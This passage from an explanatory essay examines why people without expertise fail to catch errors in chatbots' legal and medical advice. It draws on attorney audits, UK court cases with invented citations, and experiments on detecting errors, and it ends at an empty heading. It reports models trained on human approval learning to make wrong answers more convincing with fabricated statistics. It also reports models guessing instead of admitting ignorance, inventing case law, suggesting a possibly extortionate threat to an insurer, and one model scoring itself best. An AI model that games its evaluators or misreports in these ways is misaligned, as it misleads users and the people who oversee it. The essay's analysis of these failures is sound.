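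Experience does little to correct these misjudgements because feedback comes late or not at all. An immigration attorney who reviewed chatbot answers for Escher and colleagues warned that an application based on the chatbots' document lists might be accepted for processing and only later denied as incomplete. Until the denial arrived, the applicant would have reason to think the advice had worked. Someone who settles a claim for too little may never learn what it was worth.

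Even a clear result is hard to interpret, since the quality of the advice doesn't always determine who wins. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for a legal problem of their own. Favourable outcomes were most common when the other side had no lawyer either, and least common when it had one. Some people who credited AI with a win may simply have faced a weak opponent.

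Most of the 153 posts didn't mention any checking. In about 17%, the poster reported comparing the advice with another AI model, an authoritative source or a professional, and in about 20%, the poster asked the Reddit community to assess it while there was still time to change course. The real share of people who check could be quite different, because some posters may have checked without saying so and people who write about their legal disputes on Reddit are an unusual group. Owens and colleagues argue that users who can't assess whether advice is correct judge it by what they can assess, such as whether it reads like a lawyer's work and whether it reassures them.

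### What attorneys found in chatbots' answers

The audit by Escher and colleagues, from November 2026, provides the expert view that the British experiments lack. American states generally allow anyone to give general information about the law but allow only licensed attorneys to give legal advice, which means applying the law to a particular person's situation. The researchers collected 65 court decisions about people who had given legal help without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a conversation with three requests. In one, a couple in Ohio behind on their mortgage ask a chatbot which documents to file in court, then ask it to write them, and finally ask which other authorities to cite.

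The researchers gave these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified whether each response contained legal advice. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 on the responses in a 102-response test set for which two of the researchers agreed on the label.

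By this classification, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Even a flawless answer counts as legal advice if it is tailored to the user's situation, so these figures aren't error rates. Most models gave legal advice more often when they were given the user's location, but the median difference was 4.4 percentage points, so they gave it almost as often without information about which state's law applied.

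Newer models gave legal advice significantly more often. Company policy may be part of the reason. Anthropic told its models in its 2023 principles to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice, and dropped that restriction in the 2026 version. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous October. But Haiku was the default model for free users and Fable was the best one for paying customers, so they differed in more than policy. Other differences could also explain the overall trend, since all 14 models from before October 2025 were ones anyone can download, several of them very small, whereas six of the nine later ones were commercial products.

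About 81% of responses recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but only 61.5% did so firmly. Newer models seemed to do this less often, though that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The decline within conversations was clearer. Referrals were less frequent after the second request than after the first for 22 of the 23 models, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. In the Ohio example, the couple ask for the actual documents in the second request, so someone who reads only the final draft may never see the recommendation to have a lawyer look at it.

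Four attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each. One specialised in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury. They praised some things, such as lists of organisations that could help, but also found many faults. A lay reader could have spotted some of these faults in the text, at least in part.

| What the attorneys found | What a lay reader could have seen |
| --- | --- |
| The chatbot set the opening demand in an injury claim too low | The demand, but not what similar claims are worth |
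| It didn't ask a car accident victim about neurological injuries | Very little, since people tend to think of broken bones |
| It told a homeowner how to stop a foreclosure sale without asking about their finances | That it hadn't asked, though perhaps not why this mattered |
| It asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas | The questions, but not necessarily that the answers lacked the protection of lawyer-client confidentiality |
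| It suggested threatening an insurer with a complaint to the regulator, which may count as extortion | The threat, which could pass for firm negotiating |
| It listed too few documents for an immigration application | A list, with no sign that it was incomplete |
| It recommended submitting a document that doesn't exist | The document's name, which the reader could have looked up |
| It gave detailed directions without explaining the alternatives | Most of this, because the answer offered only one course of action |

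Lay readers had the best chance of spotting faults in how the chatbot conducted the conversation. Anyone can notice that it recommended bankruptcy without asking any questions first, or that it offered only one option. Faults in the legal content were much harder to see. A low opening demand is especially hard to spot because the answer gives a definite figure and nothing about it looks wrong. The injured person might even be reassured that the figure seems reasonable.

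Asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested strategies such as filing for bankruptcy, which would halt the sale. The foreclosure attorney thought the homeowners were asking the wrong question. The attorney would first have found out whether the homeowner qualified for any alternative to foreclosure, and whether a delay would help, for instance by giving them time to sell the house for more. A homeowner who only wanted to know how to stop the sale would have judged the chatbots' answers complete.

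The review shows what kinds of fault occur, but not how often, because the attorneys gave written comments and did not count errors. Some of the faults, including the recommendation of the nonexistent document, came from an obsolete model, DeepSeek's 7B chat model of 2023. The attorneys knew they were reading chatbot conversations and saw the researchers' labels beside each one. They didn't review lawyers' answers for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the same omissions a busy lawyer would have made. Escher and colleagues didn't show the conversations to lay readers, so the right-hand column of the table is a judgement about what the text revealed, not a measurement.

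### Invented citations in court

Court judgments record some of the errors that chatbot users missed. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a list of British cases involving false citations that AI may have produced. He knew of two or three when he first wrote about the subject in February 2025. The list had reached 76 by early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

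The 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. He provisionally classes 64 of them as involving litigants in person, the British term for people who represent themselves, and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms. The other 18 are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24 entries, more than any other kind of court.

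Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a dispute over £12,918 of coronavirus support payments, cited three tribunal decisions that a chatbot had invented. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC* reports that the tax authority noticed them in a written argument filed the day before the hearing. In another tax case, a former restaurateur's documents contained invented cases and real cases cited for claims they didn't support, according to City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC*. Real cases cited for the wrong claims are harder to catch than invented ones, because a search will find the case and the user has to read the judgment to discover the problem.

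A quick search can appear to confirm an invented case. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the High Court found a reference to a 2018 appeal that had never taken place, although the same two parties had been in a county court case in 2016. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the judge noted that Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, could "recreate" the false reference. A litigant who typed the citation into Google might have found apparently independent support for it.

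British courts expect people who represent themselves to verify what they submit. The leading judgment, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), concerned lawyers, and held that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research. In Gunnarsson's case, where the taxpayer had no lawyer, the Upper Tribunal judge warned against relying on AI without checking its accuracy, as Scottish Legal News reports. In *Taiwo*, the High Court said false citations are as unacceptable from people representing themselves as from lawyers, though the penalty may differ. McIlveen's *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know* reports that guidance for employment tribunals dated 22 June 2026 also says tribunals will treat invented authorities seriously.

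The responsibility extends beyond citations. On the blog Civil Litigation Brief, gexall (2026) describes a judgment of 17 September 2026 about a "skeleton" argument, which is meant to be a brief outline of a party's case. ChatGPT had drafted one that was 300 pages and 132,000 words long, when the limit was 20 pages. The litigant was still responsible for it and had to comply with the rules. Unlike an invented case, this fault was obvious to anyone who knew the page limit.

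Judges often recognise how hard this duty is for people without legal training. In one family case, a judge absolved a mother of any intention to mislead the court and said that litigants in person were in a difficult position when making legal arguments, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI in the Courtroom* that some litigants can't be expected to know that a citation is false or how to find the case.

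Lee's list can't show how often chatbots invent cases or how often users fail to notice. A false citation enters the list only if the user files it, the opponent or judge catches it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Lee finds that decision. The rise from 76 to 100 in eight weeks could have happened because more people used chatbots or because courts looked harder for false citations, even if each answer has become more reliable. The figure of 64 also doesn't show that litigants in person make more mistakes than lawyers, since nobody knows how many in each group used AI without incident.

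Counts also depend on which problems they include. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's total included a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, which did not involve invented case law.

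Some of the people on Lee's list may never have judged the answer. The tribunal in the restaurateur's case found that he had sent AI-generated documents without reviewing them. His errors show what happens when nobody reads the output critically, which is different from reading it carefully and being fooled. Most of the faults that the American attorneys found would never appear in such a list, because courts can discover that a case doesn't exist but have little reason to examine the opening demand in a claim that settled before reaching them.

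## Why fabricated, exaggerated and missing details go unnoticed

To catch an error, a reader has to suspect a particular detail, find something to check it against, and trust that check over the answer. How hard this is depends on the kind of error. A fabricated detail, such as the invented cases on Matthew Lee's list, has no basis in fact. An exaggerated detail has some basis, but the answer states it more strongly or broadly than the evidence allows. An omission is a necessary detail that the answer leaves out.

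Suppose one person asks a chatbot about their bladder infection, and another, a tenant in England, asks about a landlord who broke the law by never putting the tenancy deposit in a protection scheme. Either answer could include fabricated or exaggerated details, or leave details out.

| | Bladder infection | Unprotected deposit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated detail | It cites a treatment guideline that doesn't exist | It cites a court decision that doesn't exist |
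| Exaggerated detail | It promises that cranberry juice will clear the infection, though the evidence is that cranberry products help some women avoid repeat infections | It promises three times the deposit, though a court can award anything from one to three times |
| Omission | It leaves out that fever and back pain can mean the infection has reached the kidneys | It leaves out that a tenant who loses may have to pay some of the landlord's costs |

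### Suspecting a detail

Most people seem to know that chatbots make things up. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using 24 scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong, including one where it gave legal advice. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as hallucinations (plausible but false statements), but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as problems in how developers collect data. However, a reader can know that chatbots hallucinate and still not know which sentence to doubt, and few people have time to check them all.

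Brain recordings suggest that people miss some errors without ever doubting them. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people, mostly students, a photograph for six seconds and then an AI-written sentence about it, one word at a time. Participants correctly judged whether the sentence matched the photograph 84% of the time. When they caught a false word, scalp electrodes recorded a stronger response to it than to true words, within about 300 milliseconds. False words they missed didn't produce this stronger response.

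The missed words may have seemed ordinary to participants, who therefore never doubted them. Participants may also have been paying less attention at those moments, which would both weaken the response and make them miss the error. They had just seen the photograph, whereas someone reading about antibiotics often has nothing similar to compare the answer with.

Fabricated details can be hard to suspect because they are specific. An invented guideline with a name and a year looks like a real one, and precision usually suggests that the writer looked something up. Exaggerated details may be even less suspicious, since the reader has often heard a weaker version of the claim, as many people have about cranberry juice. An omission gives the reader nothing to suspect. An answer that leaves out the warning about kidneys may contain only true statements.

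### Finding something to compare it with

Some errors are easy to spot because the answer contradicts itself. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues describe an answer that blames food allergies on acidic fresh fruit and then recommends a diet of fresh fruit to prevent them. A careful reader can catch that without medical knowledge. Another of their examples attributes pneumonia mainly to cold temperatures and too much dairy. A reader has to know what causes pneumonia, or look it up, to reject that answer, and the claim about cold resembles what many people heard as children.

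Experts also look things up. The medical experts in that study said they had relied partly on what they already knew and partly on sources such as the NHS website and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Their training helped them choose a source and understand it.

Someone who suspects that a guideline is fabricated can often find out by searching for it. Exaggeration is harder to check because the search turns up real evidence. Someone who looks up cranberry juice and bladder infections will find encouraging studies, and has to notice that they are about preventing infections rather than treating them. Similarly, the tenant will find the figure of three times the deposit in the law, and has to notice that it is the maximum.

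To notice an omission, the reader has to compare the answer with a fuller account from another source, without knowing what to look for. A general page about bladder infections will probably list any warning signs the chatbot left out, but someone who thinks the chatbot has already answered the question has little reason to open it.

### Believing the comparison

A user who finds a source that conflicts with a chatbot's answer still has to decide which to believe. The chatbot's answer has an advantage because it addresses her own situation, while a web page is written for a general audience. If the page warns about fever and the chatbot didn't, she may conclude that the warning doesn't apply to her.

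In one experiment, readers accepted many wrong answers even though they had the source in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another ten evaluators, students who could program in Python, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

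Both groups judged the models' output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the passage questions, the researchers tried two kinds of training. One rewarded arguments that people judging similar arguments would probably have accepted. The other rewarded answers that users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, would probably have preferred.

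| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers had barely become more correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, since there were only two answers to choose from.

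Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws, such as starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After RLHF, they were more consistent and their evidence looked better. In one case, the model generated an argument that moving money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds, supported by fabricated statistics about how much open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed because of the numbers, although even real figures about national economies wouldn't have shown that publishers gain.

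The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators used their full three minutes, but that was only enough time to compare the argument with a small part of the text. The programmers had a similar problem because the model wrote code that was harder to follow after RLHF. They relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

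These results are best read as historical evidence. Both models were small and dated from 2023. One of them, Llama 2, could take in only about 4,000 tokens, less than the average passage, so it may have been easier for training to improve its arguments than its answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval, and a model trained that way will learn to pass easy tests.

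The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Developers now also use other signals, such as criteria OpenAI derives from physicians' comments, so the effect in current chatbots could be much larger or smaller.

### How many planted errors readers caught

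In a study published in 2026 but using much older models, Agarwal and colleagues tested lay readers and medical experts on the same false answers. They started with 2,077 health questions from three collections. HealthQA has 1,141 short questions that medical experts wrote about articles on a health website. MedicationQA has 690 short questions from the public, mostly about drugs. LiveQA has 246 real questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The LiveQA questions average 42 words and often describe the person's circumstances. For example, an airport worker with shingles asks when it is safe to go back to work.

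For 1,539 of the questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) the correct answer and told it to write a plausible but incorrect one. Roughly equal numbers of these answers contradicted known facts, contradicted themselves or didn't fit the question. The other 538 answers had no planted error. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one then judged a sample of 500 answers. Each person had two hours for 50 answers, or a little over two minutes each.

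| | Experts' macro-F1 | Lay readers' macro-F1 | Experts' accuracy | Lay readers' accuracy | Accuracy of calling every answer false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthQA | 0.79 | 0.65 | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| MedicationQA | 0.71 | 0.57 | 73% | 58% | 74% |
| LiveQA | 0.57 | 0.47 | 59% | 51% | 71% |

Overall, the experts' macro-F1 was about 0.70 and the lay readers' about 0.57. About 74% of the answers were false, so someone could have reached that accuracy by calling every answer false without reading it. Lay readers were less accurate than that on all three sets, and experts were more accurate only on HealthQA. Reading the answers still had some value, because calling them all false would have produced a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

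Discrimination, calculated from the published scores, was about 50 percentage points for lay readers on HealthQA, 22 on MedicationQA and 8 on LiveQA. For experts it was 68, 46 and 16. If the sample had the same share of false answers as the full set, lay readers accepted roughly 41% of the false answers on HealthQA, 45% on MedicationQA and 53% on LiveQA.

The LiveQA questions are the most like what people type into a chatbot, and even the experts did poorly on them. An answer to the airport worker can be true of shingles in general but wrong for someone who meets hundreds of people a day. However, LiveQA was the smallest set and probably supplied only about 60 of the 500 sampled answers, so its figures are the least certain.

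The expert standard is also somewhat doubtful. An answer counted as false if GPT-3.5 had been told to falsify it. Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts agreed with these labels almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 59% to 81%. Some labels are debatable. Asked what hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, GPT-3.5 wrote "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." The answer is useless, but a reader who didn't call it false wasn't clearly mistaken. If many labels were like this, both groups judged better than their scores suggest.

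Planted errors help compare groups of readers, because everyone judges the same answers and the researchers know where the errors are. But they are a poor guide to how often people accept errors in ordinary use. Physicians in an evaluation cited by *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patient questions unsafe, far below three-quarters. In HealthQA, an estimated 57% of the answers that lay readers accepted were false. If only one answer in ten had been false, about 5% of the answers the same readers accepted would have been false.

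Errors written on request, like the inaccurate replies in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, may be cruder than natural ones. The participants knew they were looking for errors and encountered them constantly, which probably made them more suspicious than someone reading an answer at home. People may therefore miss a larger share of natural errors than of planted ones, but the study can't confirm this.

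### Exaggeration that nobody asked for

Models also exaggerate without being told to. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for claims that had become broader. For example, if a study found that a drug helped the patients in one trial, a summary might state that the drug helps patients, or recommend it.

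Most of the models broadened claims even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten date from early 2025 or before, so current models may behave differently. A broader claim isn't always wrong, since some findings apply beyond the people in the trial.

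This kind of exaggeration is hard to notice because it usually consists of leaving something out. "The drug helps patients" is shorter and clearer than a sentence specifying that the patients were men over 65 with mild symptoms. A woman of 40 could see from the longer version that the result might not apply to her, but she would have no reason to suspect this from the shorter one.

### Omissions

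Most of the severe errors in a large test of medical advice from language models were omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians rated how much harm could come from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

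The latest version, with results from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than following even the worst system's advice.

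The physicians' list exposed omissions that a lay reader would probably miss because, as Wu and colleagues write, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

An incomplete answer can look like the more careful one. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with preventive medicines, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. The researchers' abbreviated version of this second answer includes no referral, and they present it as the weaker one. But a patient might well prefer it, because it lists many precautions and lets her continue the treatment.

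The 80% figure depends partly on strict grading. The language model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The questions were also difficult ones from doctors to specialists, so the rates don't apply to a member of the public asking about a rash. But a lay reader is much less able than a doctor to fill in what an answer leaves out.

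Doctors' own plans were also incomplete. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for the same cases. Those who used GPT-5.4 scored higher than those without AI but lower than the leading models alone, and they often left out appropriate suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. The comparison may favour the models somewhat, since the researchers used eight language models to generate possible actions for the list. Still, a second opinion from a generalist won't necessarily reveal what a chatbot omitted.

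*IatroBench* (2026) also found that all six models tested had higher harm scores for what they left out (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for what they recommended (at most 0.61). Claude Opus, one of the six, did the scoring and gave itself the best score for omissions, so the ranking of the models deserves less weight than the finding that all six did worse on omissions.

### Why people may prefer a wrong answer to none

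Readers who sense that something is wrong may still prefer a doubtful answer to no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 experiment with 599 Americans. Each participant read 18 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and geography, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. As many replies were deliberately false as were true. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals, in which the chatbot wrote that it was unable to answer.

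Participants partly distinguished true answers from false ones. In the group that saw no refusals, they rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 out of 5 and of false ones at 3.06. In the other four groups, satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones, but between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals. Participants were most satisfied with refusals that were rare and came with a reason, such as conflicting information, but still much less satisfied than with false answers.

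When a chatbot sometimes refused to answer, people rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that always answered. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty also saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers (0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for those who tolerated it better).

These participants had nothing at stake, and people are understandably dissatisfied when a question goes unanswered. Someone asking how much of a drug to give a child might well prefer a refusal to a guess. But a developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings from ordinary conversations would reward it for guessing.

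Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

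These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so they aren't overall error rates. A model that answered 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers. When a model replies that it doesn't know, the reader has no error to detect. A guess usually looks like any other answer, so nothing in it warns the reader that it may be wrong.

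## What testing familiar questions shows about unfamiliar ones

When an answer gives no sign that it is wrong, people can test the chatbot on subjects they know to help decide how far to trust it. A nurse might ask about wound care, and someone who has had diabetes for twenty years might ask about insulin, and both could check the answers themselves. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know, which this test doesn't cover. Testers can only ask questions they think of, so they have to guess how the chatbot will do on the rest.

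### Questions a tester can't imagine

Thinking of a good question about a subject takes some knowledge of it. Freeman and colleagues cite a study by Miyake and Norman, who wrote that a novice lacks "the proper framework within which to ask questions".

The professionals Freeman and colleagues interviewed see this constantly. After searching the internet, a patient with a raised white blood cell count asked a family doctor whether it could be lymphoma. The doctor explained the risk factors, none of which applied, and went through the patient's history to find more likely causes. Another patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse asked what prompted the question and learned that the patient was mainly worried about staying eligible for a weight-loss drug.

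If these patients had tested a chatbot, they might have asked whether a high white cell count can mean lymphoma and whether people with diabetes always need insulin. Even if it had answered both correctly, they would not have learned whether it asks for a medical history or finds out what is worrying someone.

The volunteer at the tenants' group has the same problem. Someone who has helped with many deposit disputes can write good questions about cleaning charges and unprotected deposits, but may never think to ask what happens when a landlord sells the building halfway through a tenancy if no tenant has brought that case to the group. Writing fifty more questions won't help much, because they will come from the same experience. A collection of other people's real cases can include situations the volunteer hasn't seen.

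### What thirty correct answers establish

Suppose a tester asks 30 familiar questions and finds no errors. If the chatbot's error rate on familiar questions is p, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^30. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on familiar questions is below about 9.5%.

This conclusion holds only if the 30 questions are a fair sample of familiar questions and the tester would have caught every error. A tester who misses half the errors can only conclude that the error rate is below about 19%.

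Results on familiar questions don't show how often a model gets unfamiliar ones wrong. Suppose the true error rates are 2% on familiar questions and 20% on unfamiliar ones, and that 30% of real use is unfamiliar. The overall error rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, nearly four times the familiar rate, and about four-fifths of the errors come from unfamiliar questions. A tester who asks 30 familiar questions would still have a 55% chance of getting 30 correct answers. If the unfamiliar rate were 50%, the overall rate would be 16.4%, but the tester's chance of getting 30 correct answers would still be 55%.

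A run of 300 correct answers to familiar questions would lower the upper bound on the error rate for such questions to about 1%, but it would leave the error rate for unfamiliar questions as uncertain as before. Testing ten unfamiliar questions from real use would be far more informative. If the error rate for unfamiliar questions were 20%, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten answers was wrong, though the tester would need help to recognise it.

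Without such help, the tester has to assume something about how performance on one kind of question relates to performance on another.

### How people generalise from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people who have seen a model answer one question change their beliefs about whether it will answer another correctly. They call this the "human generalization function".

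People recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two standard tests for language models and covered 79 tasks, including law, business, arithmetic and logic puzzles. One of the tests was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

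Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people little evidence about whether a model can add. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and then chose mostly those pairs for the next stage. They collected 18,480 examples this way.

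People generalised in fairly predictable ways. On 492 further pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. BERT estimated that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

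These habits can make a more capable model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon discovers the weaker model's limits and uses it only for arithmetic, but may trust the stronger model with all of mathematics after seeing it solve advanced problems. With 100 questions of each kind, the user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones from the weaker model, and 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones from the stronger model. The user is worse off with the stronger model if the harm from the wrong answers outweighs the benefit of the extra right ones.

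The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. Let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer a question correctly. Each correct answer adds b to the model's total, and each wrong answer adds α(1 − b), where α is the weight on wrong answers. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1. Someone with α = 1 would use the model whenever they were at least 50% sure of it, and someone with α = 99 only when they were at least 99% sure.

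| | Score when 50% sure is enough | Score when 99% sure is necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score in the second case.

The real effect is much smaller than in the calculus example. When α is 99, almost the whole score comes from questions that a model gets wrong, and the division removes any credit for getting fewer wrong. The scores imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. GPT-4's errors were thus slightly more likely to occur where people trusted it, but it also made fewer errors, so the scores don't show that a patient would have been safer with Alpaca.

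Llama 2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

No one seems to have repeated this survey with current models, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's assumptions to change as they learned what language models can do.

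### Judging a model by what people find hard

People also misjudge models by assuming that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people inferred too much from a model's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, potential users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that were less like what a person might have said, although the more human-like ones were equally uninformative.

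A tester can therefore trust a chatbot too much or too little. After seeing it explain a difficult tax rule, a tester may assume it will get a simple deadline right. Someone who catches it miscounting the letters in a word may dismiss its good advice about medicines.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less sign of this habit. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either among the simplest diagrams or among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be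 due to chance.

Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but only slightly. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may reasonably have expected their results to differ from what they had seen. Still, someone who reacts this weakly to an error rate they have just watched would probably also learn too little from their own test.

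### Why exams work better for people

A few questions are usually enough to test a person. For example, a law student who can explain a rule can normally apply it to a simple case, so an examiner doesn't need to ask about every case.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the concepts it tests. People misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will expose the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Good exams consist of such questions. But a keystone works for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in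 the same ways as people.

To see whether this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified more than a quarter of its examples, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labelled them as not rhyming.

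The models in this experiment, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, have since been replaced, and none of the concepts came from medicine or law. Current models probably do better on the same tasks. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the exact rates, and it applies directly to lay testers. They can most easily mark questions that ask for definitions and general rules, such as what a deposit protection scheme is. Correct answers to those would be good evidence that a human adviser could handle a tenant's case, but weaker evidence that a chatbot could.

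### No safe range of easy questions

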